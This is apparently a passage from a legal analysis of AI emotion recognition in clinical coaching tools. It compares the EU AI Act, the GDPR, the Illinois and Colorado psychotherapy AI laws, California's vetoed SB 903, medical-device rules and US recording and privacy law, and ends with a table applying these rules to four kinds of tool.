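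Ranking patients by how angry they look is not an examination, but it would still fall under the general rule for settings other than work and education. Article 5(1)(f) therefore probably doesn't ban it, though it is a bad use of AI. It could be illegal for other reasons, such as discrimination, since the software might misread the faces of people with Parkinson's disease. The AI Act also classes emergency triage systems as high-risk.

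A microphone in the consulting room picks up the doctor's voice as well as the patient's. The Commission accepts that a system aimed at other people will sometimes analyse staff, but the hospital must take steps to avoid this and ensure that it doesn't harm them. For example, the tool could separate the speakers and discard the doctor's voice before estimating any emotion. The Commission's allowance for incidental analysis would not cover a tool designed to rate both people.

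### The EU's other rules

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required a hospital to tell people when it is using emotion recognition on them. The article does not require the hospital to ask their permission, so it falls well short of requiring meaningful consent.

Emotion recognition can be illegal under privacy law even where the AI Act's ban doesn't apply. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to recognise the emotions of customers and employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The AI Act's ban would not cover the customers, because they were not at work. The GDPR is even stricter in a clinic because it gives health data special protection.

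The Act classes any emotion recognition it does not ban as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as the EU first planned. Developers will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. For example, a developer that sells a tool for neurology clinics probably could not train it only on the faces of healthy people. But the duty to state accuracy may help less than it seems, because a developer could choose a measure that makes the system look better, like the one on which SenseVoice scored 92.5% in the spine-clinic study.

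These rules largely don't apply to a tool that uses only transcripts, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. The GDPR would still require the hospital to tell patients what it does with their words. If the tool scored clinicians' performance or graded students, it would be high-risk under the Act's separate rules on employment and education.

The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The same limits apply to systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

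These bans would miss much unethical emotional influence. If software prompted a surgeon to seek consent while a patient was frightened, the hospital could argue that the operation was the right treatment and did him no significant harm. Fear isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, though the patient might qualify because of his age or a disability. A comforting phrase chosen to raise satisfaction scores would rarely cause enough harm to be illegal. The frightened patient could still argue under ordinary medical law that his consent was invalid.

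### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy in August 2025. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) quotes four things that a licensed professional may not allow AI to do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- "detect emotions or mental states"

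A therapist can make an AI-written treatment plan legal by reviewing and approving it, but the clause on emotions has no such exception. The clause also doesn't mention biometric data, so it seems to cover an LLM that rates a transcript as well as software that analyses a voice. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each, according to *IL: first state to bar AI from mental health therapy*, a notice from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators.

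Software that only counts a therapist's open questions is probably legal because it doesn't detect emotions, but scoring how well the therapist responded to a client's fear requires detecting the fear first. A report that the therapist sounded irritated might also be illegal, since the clause doesn't specify whose emotions it covers. The law concerns therapy, so it wouldn't normally apply to an oncologist who used similar software while explaining a scan.

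Colorado nearly copied the Illinois clause. In February 2026, the bill that became the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) also barred therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", but legislators removed those words before the governor signed the act on 3 June. The Colorado General Assembly's signed text (2026) also lets AI communicate with a client if the therapist takes part in real time, which the original bill did not, and explicitly allows AI to help collect mood ratings and track symptoms.

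The act took effect on 12 August 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). Therapists still have to review what the AI produces, and may not let it generate therapeutic recommendations without their review and approval. That rule is easier to apply to a report after the session than to a live prompt. If the screen shows "Ask about his brother" and the therapist does so two seconds later, it is debatable whether she has reviewed the advice.

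Colorado's consent rule is stricter than the EU's duty to inform. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use isn't enough. The client can withdraw consent later, and the therapist may not deny therapy to someone who refuses. One agreement covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. A clinic with permission to use AI to draft notes would therefore probably need to ask again before using the recordings to analyse emotions or coach its therapists.

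Colorado's act exempts accredited or approved training programmes that use AI only for education, simulation or training, as long as nobody markets it as a tool for use with clients. A licensed professional must review or control any exercise that involves clinical decisions. Practice with a simulated patient fits this exemption well, but a commercial product that analyses real sessions probably doesn't. Researchers may also test AI, so the act permits the trials that this technology still lacks. A registered ethics board must oversee the research, and researchers can't offer the AI to consumers or use it to provide therapy outside the study.

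### California's veto and the other states

California came close to passing its own limits on emotion detection. Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill, SB 903, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill would have allowed therapists to use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and required clear disclosure and consent before AI recorded a session. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* also lists detecting emotions among the things AI could not do independently or without professional review. It is unclear from that summary whether a therapist's review would have made emotion detection legal, as it would have for treatment plans.

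The California Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records the veto but not the governor's reasons. The bill covered much more than emotion detection, so the veto can't be read as a verdict on that technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) shows that legislators were largely worried about chatbots acting as therapists.

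The same worry seems to have driven most other state laws. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) summarises new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, and notes that Nevada acted in 2025. It mentions no ban on detecting emotions in any of them. Illinois may be the only state with such a ban, though short summaries can leave out individual clauses.

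### When the software is a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, monitor or treat a disease. A report on how often a doctor interrupts patients is not a device. A tool that alerts the doctor when a patient sounds worried probably isn't one either, if it is meant only to improve the conversation. But it probably would be if its maker claimed it could detect depression or an anxiety disorder.

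The maker's label alone doesn't determine how regulators treat a product, because they also look at how the maker promotes it. Canary Speech calls its indicators "nondiagnostic", but its chief executive's story about the new mother comes close to describing a screening test for depression.

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can check the basis for each recommendation themselves. A tool that quotes what a patient said about his brother's death would meet that condition more easily than one that gives only a distress score. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or certain signals, so some voice tools with a medical purpose may not qualify. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before its maker can sell it.

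### Recording and privacy outside psychotherapy

Most American medical visits fall outside the laws on AI therapy, so older rules on recording and privacy matter more. Federal law generally lets people record a conversation if one participant agrees, and the doctor can be that participant. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone's agreement, which helps explain why patients there have sued over ambient scribes.

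WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 690, ends individuals' right to sue under the "pen register" and "trap and trace" provisions of the state's privacy statute. Those provisions cover information about a communication, such as the number dialled, and not what people say, so the change shouldn't stop patients from suing over secretly recorded visits.

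The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts how clinics and their contractors share patients' information, but does little to stop hospitals from using it for coaching. A hospital may use patient information without asking for permission each time for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include training staff and evaluating clinicians' performance. If state law allowed the recording, a hospital could probably use it to coach the doctor without separate consent. The scribe company would have less freedom, because its contract with the hospital must limit what it does with identifiable recordings.

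Laws on biometric data may not cover AI that reads patients' emotions. An Illinois statute requires written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint or face scan, but it excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting.

American clinicians have few protections against emotional scoring by an employer. California has added one with SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems for disciplinary decisions, dismissals or behavioural analyses, according to WilmerHale. A Californian hospital couldn't dismiss a doctor on an AI empathy score alone, but a manager who considered the score along with other evidence might still give it too much weight.

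### Four uses compared

The table applies these rules to four kinds of coaching tool. "Probably" marks a reading that a court could reject.

| Use | EU | Therapy in Illinois | Therapy in Colorado | Other US medical visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alert based on the patient's voice | Probably legal if the hospital tells the patient; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Illegal | Legal if the therapist reviews the advice; written consent for any recording | Usually legal, subject to recording, privacy and device laws |
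| Score for the warmth of the clinician's voice, sent to a manager | Probably illegal | Possibly illegal, because the ban doesn't specify whose emotions it covers | No specific ban; written client consent for the recording | Usually legal; in California, not as the sole basis for discipline or dismissal |
| Reading of a student's face during practice with a simulated patient | Probably legal if it can't affect marks or certification | Unclear for trainee therapists, since no real client is present | Legal in an approved programme that meets the training conditions | Usually legal |
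| LLM search of a transcript for missed empathic opportunities | Probably outside the emotion ban; high-risk if it evaluates staff or students | Probably illegal if it identifies emotions | Legal with written consent to transcription and review by the therapist | Usually legal if the recording was legal |
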